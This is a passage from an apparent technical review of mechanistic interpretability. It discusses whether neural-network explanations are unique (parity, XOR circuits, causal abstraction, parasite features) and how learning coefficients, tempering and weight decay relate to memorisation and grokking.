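Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic prompts that require the answer in the next token, so their findings describe what a model does in one pass. If the model can write out intermediate steps, the findings are still relevant to how reliable each step is and which steps it can do at once, but they don't establish a limit on what it can work out over thousands of steps. The same model could be very bad at multiplying two long numbers in one pass but good at it when it writes out the steps, just as most people multiply long numbers much better on paper than in their heads.

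Nikankin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that improving language models' mathematics may require fundamental changes to training or architecture. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, but it is hard to say whether this confirms or refutes the suggestion. Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, which could count as a fundamental change to training or as a new way of using the same kind of network. If the newer models still rely on heuristics within each forward pass, their progress does count against the stronger claim that such models can't become good at mathematics. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to repeat the neuron analysis on a recent model, both when it must answer in a single token and at each step of a written solution.

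## Why a decomposition is not unique

Someone who repeated the neuron analysis on a recent model would very likely find rules of some kind. They would learn little from that alone, because a researcher can break almost any computation into rules if there is no limit on their number or kind. Another researcher with equally good evidence might also find a different set.

### A bag of unlimited size

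The heuristics hypothesis, from the 2024 LessWrong post discussed earlier, is the boldest claim about such rules. The claim is that a neural network consists entirely of heuristics, in the post's broad sense of simple local functions, with several in each layer that feed into those in later layers.

The post describes three degrees of success. In a weak victory, researchers could keep only the heuristics from any single run of a model and still closely reproduce its output. In a medium victory, they would also know which heuristics the model uses for a whole class of inputs, as with GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects. In a strong victory, they would know every heuristic in the model and how they all combine. None of these requires a unique decomposition, and the post accepts several explanations of the same run as long as each is faithful, complete, minimal and comprehensible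 to people.

The author admitted that an unlimited bag of heuristics makes the hypothesis compatible with anything a future system might do, but replied that people should be able to understand the resulting decomposition, a claim that could turn out to be false. One commenter objected that understandable parts don't make an understandable whole, since a computer described gate by gate is hard to understand even though each logic gate is easy. The author replied that researchers would have automated help and probably wouldn't need to understand that many heuristics at once.

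The commenter suggested some limits that would turn the idea into a hypothesis capable of failing, for example:

- Each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones and affects fewer than five later ones.
- Its inputs and outputs carry at most 30 bits.
- The model uses it in fewer than five different ways across the data.
- The model has fewer than 50 layers of heuristics.

The author agreed that limits would strengthen the hypothesis but wanted to do more empirical work before choosing any. This is understandable, since nobody has a good reason to prefer a limit of five inputs to a limit of eight. But even a rough limit can be informative. Llama3-8B needs about 200 neurons in each of its later layers for arithmetic, and many of them add directly to the logit of the answer. If their sum counts as a heuristic, it has far more than five inputs. Then either the limit must exempt sums, or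 the arithmetic results are already evidence against this version of the hypothesis.

### Parity of ten bits

Limits matter because the same behaviour can take a few rules of one type or hundreds of another to describe. Suppose a network receives ten bits and has to output their *parity*, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

A flat list of rules could detect whether a ten-bit input has an odd number of 1s. Each rule would match a pattern in the input and switch the output to 1. A rule that ignored one of the bits would match both an odd input and the even input that differs from it only in that bit, so it would wrongly output 1 for the even one. Every rule therefore has to check all ten bits, and so covers only one input. Half of the 1,024 possible inputs are odd, so the list needs 512 rules.

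A chain needs only nine XOR gates. An XOR gate has two inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The first gate combines bits 1 and 2, the second combines the result with bit 3, and so on. For 20 bits, the flat list grows to 524,288 rules and the chain to 19 gates.

Testing outputs on ten-bit inputs can't distinguish the list from the chain. Limiting each rule to fewer than five inputs excludes the list and allows the chain. But the limit still leaves more than one answer, because XOR gives the same result however the bits are grouped. There are 34,459,425 ways to join ten bits with nine XOR gates, and they all satisfy the limit. To find out which of them a network uses, if any, an experimenter has to examine the network's intermediate values.

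### Swapping one variable

*Causal abstraction* is a formal framework for testing claims about these intermediate values. Very roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. It adds the units digits, adds the tens digits, and has a variable for the carry, which is 1 if the units add up to more than 9. An *interchange intervention* tests whether a language model has such a variable:

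1. Choose a base input, such as 27 + 64, and a source input, such as 18 + 11.
2. Run the algorithm on the source and record the carry, which is 0.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but set the carry to 0. The units digit is still 1, but the tens digit is now 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, so the answer is 81 instead of 91.
4. Run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly hold the carry.
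5. Run the network on the base with those activations inserted, and check whether it answers 81.

Inside the network, this is ordinary activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts a particular wrong sum. If the activations held the source's whole answer, we would expect 29, and if they held nothing relevant, the answer would stay at 91.

The usual score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree:

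$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[N(b;\,V \leftarrow V(s)) = A(b;\,v \leftarrow v(s))\big]$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, and $D$ is a set of pairs $(b, s)$ of base and source inputs. The arrows mean that the experimenter replaces the activations $V$ and the variable $v$ with their values on the source input. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

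A strict version, *constructive abstraction*, assigns each variable its own non-overlapping group of neurons and a rule for translating the group's activations into the variable's value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the groups are necessary because two models can agree under corresponding interventions without anyone knowing where in the network each variable is.

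Networks may not keep variables in separate neurons. Suppose one neuron holds $c + d$ and another holds $c - d$, where $c$ is the carry and $d$ is something unrelated. Swapping either neuron's activation changes both $c$ and $d$. But the sum of the two activations is $2c$ and their difference is $2d$, so an experimenter can swap the carry alone by swapping the sum and keeping the difference fixed.

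An *alignment map* $\phi$ converts activations into such new coordinates. The experimenter applies $\phi$ to the activations from both runs, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. *Distributed alignment search* trains $\phi$ by gradient descent so that the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's. The original version of the method allows only rotations of the activation space.

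*Causal scrubbing* is a variant that swaps activations in ways that shouldn't change the output if the hypothesis is right. Under the carry hypothesis, for example, the model should still answer 91 to 27 + 64 when its carry activations are replaced with those from 38 + 45, which also has a carry. The experimenter also replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs, then measures how well the model still performs. This tests whether the hypothesis omits anything important. An interchange intervention on a single variable doesn't test this, because the rest of the network runs as usual.

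### Forty-five thousand readings of XOR

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* how many explanations of the same network can pass tests like these. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes the XOR of two inputs, using two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

Starting from the network, they ran every possible sub-network on its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. Starting from the algorithm, they took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. Both formulas could be mapped onto the network, in 159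 ways altogether, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

Many of these explanations differ less than the numbers suggest. In another network of the same size, one neuron, P, can be read as "not both inputs are 1" and another, Q, as "neither input is 1". A neuron in the next layer can then be read as "P or Q" or simply as "P":

| Inputs | P | Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
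| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two readings differ only when P is 0 and Q is 1, and no input produces that combination. An interchange intervention can produce it by running the network on 0, 0 and inserting P's activation from a run on 1, 1. Méloux and colleagues tested readings of a circuit without such swaps, which is presumably one reason so many passed.

Other differences are only a matter of labels. Two of the formulas that fit this network are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". They use the same neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. But some of the ambiguity is real. The intermediate result "at least one" fits either of two neurons equally well, so the test doesn't show where the network computes it.

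The number of explanations grows quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks at once and may have less spare capacity for each.

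These results assume that every intermediate value is a single bit, and the search from circuits also assumes that each gate is located in one neuron. Allowing groups of neurons would only add explanations. The bigger assumption is that an explanation is valid if it passes one test perfectly on a tiny task. Also requiring swap tests, labels that don't just reverse 0 and 1, and correct predictions for damaged networks would leave fewer explanations, but nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

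### The same problem in larger models

Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but researchers can look for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any perfect circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

Similarly, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are not unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the inputs varied but the task stayed the same, the search found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. The paper calls this "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised for particular inputs but aren't.

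*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis instead of the inputs and found that different defensible choices led to circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. The two findings are compatible, since a search could be robust to changes of wording and still depend heavily on how the researcher sets it up. But when it does depend on the setup, an analyst's arbitrary decision affects what the explanation predicts.

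Ambiguity also varies from prompt to prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies models from three families as they answer questions in ordinary language, and tests every subset of the groups of neurons that a circuit study would report. Alternative groups were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. This is plausible because when two answers are nearly tied, many different small changes can switch the model from one to the other.

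### Maps that do the work themselves

The search for neurons that match an algorithm gets much easier if the alignment map can be more complicated than a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task passes as an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

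- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all finite texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The carry example shows roughly why this is true. By the second assumption, the activations identify the whole prompt, so a sufficiently complicated map can work out the carry from them even if the network never does. After the swap, the new coordinates hold the source's carry and everything about the base, which is enough to calculate that the algorithm would answer 81. By the third assumption, some activations make the network answer 81, and the reverse map can supply them. The network then appears to follow the algorithm even though the map did the addition.

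The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be found in practice by training reversible neural networks as maps. They used Pythia models on the indirect-object task, with an algorithm that has one variable for the order of the names. Only the two larger models they tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn the task. Yet the maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, including untrained models with random weights, on which they reached 100% accuracy. The theorem's fifth assumption is false for those untrained models, so the problem also occurs in cases the proof does not cover.

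Rotations gave more sensible results. On the model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the accuracy of a rotation roughly followed the model's own performance, whereas a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Sutter and colleagues advise using rotations when there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable along straight directions. But the storage may be more complicated, and they cite the helices that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers as one example. A simple map may therefore miss a real variable, while a flexible one may appear to find a variable that the network doesn't have.

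The flexible maps had limits. On a different task, comparing vectors, one algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy whichever map the team used, probably because the maps were too small. More importantly, the map had low accuracy on the indirect-object task when its training data did not include the names in the test sentences. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of finding the variable.

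### A carry that the model may not use

Sutter and colleagues (2026) show that linear maps can also be misleading. They begin with a thought experiment in which a language model is given one extra neuron that is 1 if the subject of the sentence is feminine and −1 if it is masculine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model presumably also has a direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can link the two, so that swapping the subject's gender also moves the activations along the direction for number. The swap then makes it look as if the model follows the rule "masculine subjects take *is*, feminine subjects take *are*".

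They call such a variable a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with another that changes the output, although the model doesn't connect them in normal use. They prove that a linear map can produce one if both directions exist and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. They also trained maps on Pythia-1B to find the absurd rule about gender and verbs, and found it with strong effects.

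The carry in two-digit addition is a more worrying case, because a researcher might well believe that the model represents it. Llama3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but earlier work using rotations could not find the carry in the model. Sutter and colleagues allowed slightly more freedom by following the rotation with a linear transformation of just two coordinates. Their interventions worked well, especially in layer 20, so by the usual standard they had found the carry.

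They then removed these two dimensions from the model's activations at that layer. If the model needed them for carrying, its accuracy should have dropped sharply, but it only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Plotting the two dimensions showed that one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, while a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. For the number of a verb's subject, a variable that Pythia-1B probably does use, the direction that separated the values lined up with the direction that changed the output.

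This is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't rely on this particular carry variable in this layer. It isn't conclusive, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, because another part of the model might take over after the removal, as the backup heads do in GPT-2. It also doesn't show that the model never computes a carry anywhere. But it fits the other accounts of arithmetic, in which models combine angles, or an estimate and a last digit, without carrying. Someone who had looked only at the successful interventions would have reported that the model adds by carrying, as taught at school.

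### Whether it matters

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view sympathetically and draw a comparison to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. If several explanations correctly predict what an intervention will do, an engineer can use whichever is most convenient. The researcher who proposed the heuristics hypothesis takes much the same position.

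How convincing this is depends on which predictions one needs. The parasitic carry can be used to make Llama3.1-8B's answers 10 too high or too low, but not to predict which sums the model will get wrong. The flat list and the chain for parity agree on all ten-bit inputs, but only the chain suggests what to expect with an eleventh bit. Non-uniqueness therefore matters most for questions about generalisation, because explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on new ones. Researchers can use such disagreements to decide what to test next.

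A second reply is that there is a right explanation, but the usual tests are too weak to identify it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. They argue that the ideal explanation of the second kind is unique. Requiring explanatory faithfulness would exclude the flat list as an account of a chain. But checking whether a step matches the activations requires a way of translating one into the other, which brings back the problem of choosing an alignment map.

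### Ranking the explanations that pass

If several explanations pass, researchers can still prefer some of them to others. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two research teams that published apparently valid but contradictory accounts of the mechanism behind the same model's behaviour on the same task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between explanations by a list of virtues from the philosophy of science, and consider simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary the most important.

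Simplicity is harder to measure than it sounds. They distinguish three versions: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These can give very different results. By the number of rules, the chain for parity beats the flat list by 9 to 512. But a program of one line can print the flat list, by going through all the inputs and keeping the odd ones, so the third measure hardly separates the two. (Other proposals measure complexity by properties of the trained network, or by the length of a proof about it.)

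Simplicity may also fail to identify a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one should reject an explanation because it has one more node than an entirely different one, and in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity could narrow the candidates to one.

An explanation is *hard to vary* if any small change makes it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this with the score

$$hv(E) = \log P(\mathbf{x}_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

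where $P(\mathbf{x}_T \mid E)$ is the probability that the explanation $E$ gives to the data used to find it, and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no slightly edited version scores higher. This penalises the habit of rescuing an explanation with exceptions, because each exception adds to $k$ and has to improve the fit by at least as much. It would also count against an eight-layer alignment map, if the complexity of the map counts as part of the explanation. But the result depends on how one measures complexity, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is still no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

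Another virtue on the list is scope, called *unification* there, which an explanation has if the same parts account for many observations that would otherwise seem unrelated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that circuits research does well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on scope, because researchers usually explain one task at a time. Induction heads are an exception, since models seem to reuse them for many tasks. By this standard, the feature for adding 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is better supported than a rule observed only in standalone sums, because it also explains how the model predicts a year in a citation.

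Success on new data, which they call *fruitfulness*, is probably the most useful of these virtues for language models, because it needs no agreed measure of complexity. A researcher can fix the explanation, including the alignment map, and then test it on cases not used to find it. The result depends heavily on how new those cases are. The flexible maps for indirect objects were nearly perfect on new sentences with familiar names, and their flaws showed only with unfamiliar names.

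## Measuring subprocesses by complexity and error

Choosing the simpler of two explanations requires a measure of simplicity, and counting rules or lines of code gives results that depend on how the explanation is written. In a series of LessWrong posts in 2025, Dmitry Vaintrob proposed measuring complexity from the network instead, by how precisely its weights have to be set for a part of the computation to work. He describes each subprocess, wherever it sits in the network, by two numbers: its complexity and the error it removes.

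### Regular verbs, irregular verbs and a memory budget

Vaintrob's first example is French verbs. Most follow a regular pattern, but a student has to memorise the forms of the rest one verb at a time. Comparing a model's scores on training and test text can't separate these two kinds of knowledge, because irregular verbs are about equally common in both. But a programmer who was short of memory would keep the regular pattern, because it handles many verbs with little code, and drop the exceptions.

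For a model that gives probabilities, suppose subprocess $i$ has complexity $c_i$ and divides the odds of a wrong answer by $e^{r_i}$. The number $r_i$ is the log-error it removes. If the subprocesses draw on independent evidence, both quantities add up:

$$C = \sum_i c_i \qquad \ln(\text{error}) \approx \ln(\text{error}_0) - \sum_i r_i$$

Here $\text{error}_0$ is the error without any subprocesses. The *learning coefficient* of a subprocess is $c_i / r_i$, and its *efficiency* is the inverse, $r_i / c_i$. If we plot complexity on the horizontal axis and log-error on the vertical axis, each subprocess is a point, and its efficiency is the slope of the line from the origin to that point.

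Suppose three subprocesses each make errors a hundred times rarer, which reduces the log-error by 4.6. If their complexities are 10, 20 and 40 units, their learning coefficients (complexity divided by the reduction in log-error) are 2.2, 4.3 and 8.7. Someone limited to 30 units of complexity in total would keep the first two.

Vaintrob also invented a task with many steps between a rule and an exception. The program has to recognise ten-letter strings that begin with a prefix from a fixed list. With an alphabet of 100 letters, the start of the list looks roughly like this:

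| Prefix length | Prefixes on the list | Error removed by all of them | Error removed by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 million |

Each row improves accuracy by the same amount but adds a hundred times as much complexity as the row above. A two-letter prefix is a rule compared with a three-letter prefix, but an exception compared with a single-letter one.

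The amount of data limits how much of this structure is visible. In a training set of a million strings, storing one whole string removes a millionth of the error on that set. A three-letter prefix removes no more than that, and a four-letter prefix removes less. A learner that tried to keep complexity low would therefore have no reason to look for prefixes of four letters or more, although they are real regularities in the task.

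### Noise as an efficiency cutoff

A trained network doesn't come with a list of its subprocesses and their costs. *Tempering* is a way to sort them without one. The experimenter adds random noise to the weights while the loss (the training error) pulls them back, so that the network wanders among weight settings $w$ with probability

$$P_T(w) \propto e^{-L(w)/T}$$

where $L$ is the loss and the temperature $T$ sets the amount of noise. A complex subprocess works only if many weights have precise values, so random changes easily break it. The loss protects it only if the network does much worse without it.

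Roughly speaking, tempering minimises $L + TC$, which puts a price of $T$ on each unit of complexity. A small subprocess that lowers the log of the loss by $r$ saves about $Lr$, so it survives if $Lr > Tc$, or

$$\frac{r}{c} > \frac{T}{L}$$

The left side is the subprocess's efficiency. As the experimenter raises $T$, the loss rises too, but more slowly, so the cutoff on the right side goes up and the least efficient subprocesses disappear first. In practice subprocesses fade gradually, and two with similar efficiencies fade together.

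Vaintrob calls some of his diagrams cartoons, and he warns that the division into separate subprocesses breaks down even in very simple cases. One problem is that subprocesses depend on one another. Suppose A has complexity 10 and doesn't reduce the error by itself, while B has complexity 1 and reduces the log-error by 5, but only by using A's output. B's efficiency is 5 if A is present and 0 if it isn't. Their combined efficiency is 5/11, and there is no correct way to divide it between them. He thinks the efficiency cutoff still makes sense, because one can look for the least complex program at each level of error without first dividing it into parts.

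### Storing 12,769 sums

Addition modulo 113 is a good test because researchers understand both ways of doing it. Picking one of 113 answers takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits, so a table of answers for all 12,769 pairs takes about 87,000 bits, or about half that if it uses the fact that $a+b = b+a$.

The alternative is the method of adding waves described earlier, in which each frequency is a subprocess that helps on every pair. Its size grows with the modulus $p$, not with $p^2$, because the network has to place each of the $p$ numbers on a circle but doesn't store anything for each pair. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (2023), a hackathon project by Nina Panickssery and Vaintrob, puts the minimum at $4p$ effective parameters for their type of network. For $p = 113$ that is 452 parameters, which would take up 14,464 bits even at 32 bits each, a sixth of the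 size of the table.

To compare efficiencies, assume that a stored answer costs about one effective parameter and that both kinds of subprocess remove a similar log-error on each pair they help with:

| Subprocess | Complexity | Pairs it helps | Pairs per unit of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One general subprocess | 452 | 12,769 | 28 |

The general subprocess is about 28 times as efficient, so its learning coefficient is about 28 times lower. The assumption of equal log-error is crude, because a single wave barely separates the right answer from some of the wrong ones. But the efficiency ratio is $p^2/(4p) = p/4$, so for a large enough $p$ the general method is more efficient whatever the constants are. For $p = 3$ the table would be less complex.

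### The learning coefficient in singular learning theory

The term "learning coefficient" comes from *singular learning theory*, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. Neural networks are models of this kind. The theory considers what share of all weight settings have a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this share shrinks approximately as

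$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. If complexity means $-\ln V$, the difficulty of hitting such a setting by chance, then it grows as $\lambda \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. So $\lambda$ is again complexity divided by log-error: halving the error that one tolerates costs another $\lambda \ln 2$ of complexity.

In an ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. It is smaller if some weights are redundant, so a model with two weights that uses only their sum has a $\lambda$ of 1/2 instead of 1. It is also smaller if the loss is very flat near its minimum. With one weight, a loss of $w^2$ gives 1/2 and a loss of $w^4$ gives 1/4. Panickssery and Vaintrob write the exponent as $d/2$ and call $d$ the learning coefficient, so their coefficient is an effective number of dimensions. The *local learning coefficient*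 applies the same idea to the weight settings near those of one trained network.

The coefficient matters because of its role in the *free energy*, which determines how much probability a Bayesian learner gives to a region of weight settings. After $n$ training examples it is approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is now the lowest average loss in the region. The learner prefers the region with the lowest $F$. Suppose one solution has a $\lambda$ that is 100 higher than another's. With 1,000 examples, the extra complexity costs 691, so the more complex solution has to have a loss at least 0.69 lower per example to win. With 10,000 examples it costs 921, and an advantage of 0.092 is enough. More data therefore makes it worthwhile to learn finer detail, as in the prefix task.

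Nobody can calculate $V(\varepsilon)$ directly for a real network, so researchers estimate $\lambda$ by tempering. They start at the trained weights and repeatedly take a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of data, plus a small random step. If $\bar L$ is the average loss along the way and $L^*$ the loss at the start, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\bar L - L^*}{T}, \qquad T = \frac{\ln n}{n}$$

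With 10,000 examples, $T$ is about 0.00092, so an average rise of 0.46 in the loss would give an estimate of 500. Lau, Murfet and Wei introduced this estimation method for neural networks and tried it on a two-neuron network and a much larger one that classifies handwritten digits. On the larger network, the sampling didn't converge, and there was no known value to compare the result with.

### Linear and quadratic growth

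Panickssery and Vaintrob tested the estimate on modular addition because theory predicts its value there. Their networks had about 500 to 8,000 neurons. For those that generalised, the estimate, averaged over five runs for each prime, grew almost exactly in proportion to $p$, at about $8p$. Theory predicted $4p$ for a single general subprocess. The largest architecture had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, but its estimates were only slightly higher.

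For comparison, they trained similar networks on a random operation, where there is nothing to learn except the individual answers. They used 80% of the pairs for training, and for $p$ up to 25 the estimate was almost exactly $0.8p^2$ plus a constant, so each training pair added about one to the estimate. The fit got worse above 25, which they attributed to the networks being too small to store so many answers.

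The agreement is surprisingly good for such a noisy procedure, but the evidence covers a narrow range. The two sets of results overlap only around $p = 23$ to 25. Extending both trends to $p = 113$ gives 904 for the general solution and 10,215 for the memorised one, but the largest prime tested was 53. The random operation was also commutative, so a network that treated $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$ alike would have at most 325 different answers to store for $p = 25$, not 500. Either the networks stored most answers twice, or the match with the number of training pairs is partly a coincidence.

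Panickssery and Vaintrob also found that, for $p = 53$, networks from different runs had between four and seven general subprocesses, but their estimated coefficients were within about 10% of one another. If complexities added up, a network with seven subprocesses should have a much higher coefficient than one with four. One possible reason is that the noise can disable most of the subprocesses as long as a couple keep working, which would also explain why the estimate is $8p$, twice the complexity of one subprocess. They expect the estimate to be independent of the number of subprocesses only for a middle range of training settings. They also mention that a network with several subprocesses has a significantly lower loss than multiplying the effects of its parts would suggest, so neither of the two sums in Vaintrob's scheme is exact even here.

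Finally, Panickssery and Vaintrob tracked the estimate during training, and report that it reflects the change from memorising to generalising even though it uses only training data. One reader couldn't see this in the graph. The estimate started to rise faster around the time of the change, but the reader suggested the falling training loss could explain that. The theory doesn't strictly apply to a network that is still changing, and Panickssery and Vaintrob say estimates made during training depend much more on the sampling settings.

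### One attention head, one kind of text

Researchers can learn little about a language model's parts from a single coefficient for the whole model. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, described a *refined* version of the coefficient to Daniel Filan in *38.2*, a 2024 podcast interview. To measure it, researchers can freeze most of the weights and add noise to only one component, or they can calculate the loss on a particular kind of text.

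His team applied both to transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. When they plotted each head's coefficient over training, heads with different functions had differently shaped curves, and a program could sort the heads by shape. One group consisted of induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Another group had memorised common combinations of tokens, and heads that had memorised more of them had higher coefficients. On computer code, the induction heads' coefficients rose and moved apart. Further analysis showed that one of these heads specialised in punctuation and other syntax.

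The team also noticed that at one stage of training the first layer's coefficient, measured against a simpler one-layer model, began to fall while the second layer's was still rising. This suggested that memorised combinations were moving from the first layer to the second, and the team confirmed this in a handful of cases. Their ablations also showed that heads in the two layers had started to work together to match nested brackets and quotation marks.

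Here the coefficient helped show where to look, and ordinary circuit methods confirmed the findings. Hoogland told Filan that other techniques could probably sort the heads as well, and that the team still didn't fully understand the model. A model with two layers and no MLPs is also very different from Llama3-8B, whose arithmetic depends mostly on MLP neurons. Researchers could in principle measure the refined coefficient for those neurons. If a rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" adds little complexity for the error it removes, it should tolerate more noise than a neuron that helps with only a few sums.

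### Why training starts with small subprocesses

Training doesn't seem to add subprocesses in order of efficiency, which is the order in which tempering removes them. It depends much more on complexity, because training has to find a subprocess before that subprocess can reduce error.

Panickssery and Vaintrob explain this in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023) by comparing an algorithm that needs 20 parameters to be right at once with one made of two separately useful parts of 10 parameters each. If each parameter had an even chance of being right, the first would take about a million guesses, and the second about a thousand for each part. Gradient descent is much more efficient than guessing, but it still follows whatever immediately lowers the loss. They therefore expect networks to favour combinations of shallow circuits and heuristics, even over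 a simpler algorithm that can't be learned in stages.

They tested part of this on images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, either of which determined the label. The two tasks had similar complexity, and the network learned both at about the same rate, although it needed only one. In their modular-addition networks, subprocesses often formed in pairs or threes, whereas a search that simply picked up the next easiest subprocess should find them one at a time and at random times. They don't have a full explanation for this.

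Parity is an extreme case. The short chain of XOR gates described earlier is a very efficient solution, but gradient descent can't find it for long strings in a reasonable time, because no partial version of the chain lowers the error. A diagram of complexity and error can therefore show which solution is best without showing whether a network will learn it.

### Grokking

The difference between the two orders helps explain *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training data, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly starts to generalise. Memorising comes first because each stored answer needs only about one weight. A general subprocess needs hundreds of weights to work together, and it does little to reduce the loss until they do.

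That leaves the question of why the network changes at all once it gets every training example right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, look for the answer in *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights. The network minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights, which is a different definition from Vaintrob's. Suppose a memorising circuit and a general one both put the right answer 10 logits ahead, the first with weights of size 30 and the second with weights of size 20. The penalties are $450\alpha$ and $200\alpha$. Training can then lower the total by shifting from the first circuit to the second, even though accuracy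 on the training data is already perfect.

The general circuit needs no changes when someone adds training examples, whereas the memorising circuit has to store each new one. Varma and colleagues inferred that there must be a critical size of training set, below which memorising is more efficient. They tested the consequences on addition modulo 113:

- Networks that could only memorise, because their labels were random, needed larger weights for the same logits as the training set grew. Networks that used the general method did not.
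- When they took a network that had generalised and continued training it on a small subset of the data, it went back to memorising. They call this *ungrokking*. Accuracy on the other sums fell sharply to near zero once the subset was below a certain size, and the strength of the weight decay made no difference to where this happened.
- Near the critical size, some networks settled on a mixture of the two circuits. In one run, accuracy on new sums rose late in training but stopped at 83%. This was hard to produce, and only about 6 of 200 runs showed it clearly.

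Varma and colleagues predicted all of this before running the experiments, so the results are strong evidence for their account of this task. They put the critical size somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 pairs. The crude count above gives a similar order of magnitude, with the general subprocess and stored answers equally complex at 452 training pairs, or at 904 using the measured $8p$. The two definitions of efficiency differ, though, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

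The main weakness of this explanation is that grokking also happens without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that something else in training has a similar effect, such as a tendency of gradient descent to find solutions with small weights. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a discussion with another researcher, Kaarel, Vaintrob reports that well-designed networks often learn modular addition quickly with no penalty on the weights, and that the choice of optimiser and a fairly high learning rate matter a great deal. In most of the architectures he and Panickssery tried, accuracy on new sums rose sharply before the network got half of its training examples right. Efficiency seems to explain which solution the network ends up with better than it explains when the network switches to it.

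A language model should improve more gradually, without the same sudden switch, as it replaces narrow subprocesses with broader ones. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation relies on two distinct clusters of circuits, one quick to find but inefficient and the other slow to find but efficient, with nothing in between. A language model presumably has subprocesses all along that range, like the prefixes of different lengths.

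### Scoring an explanation by its proof

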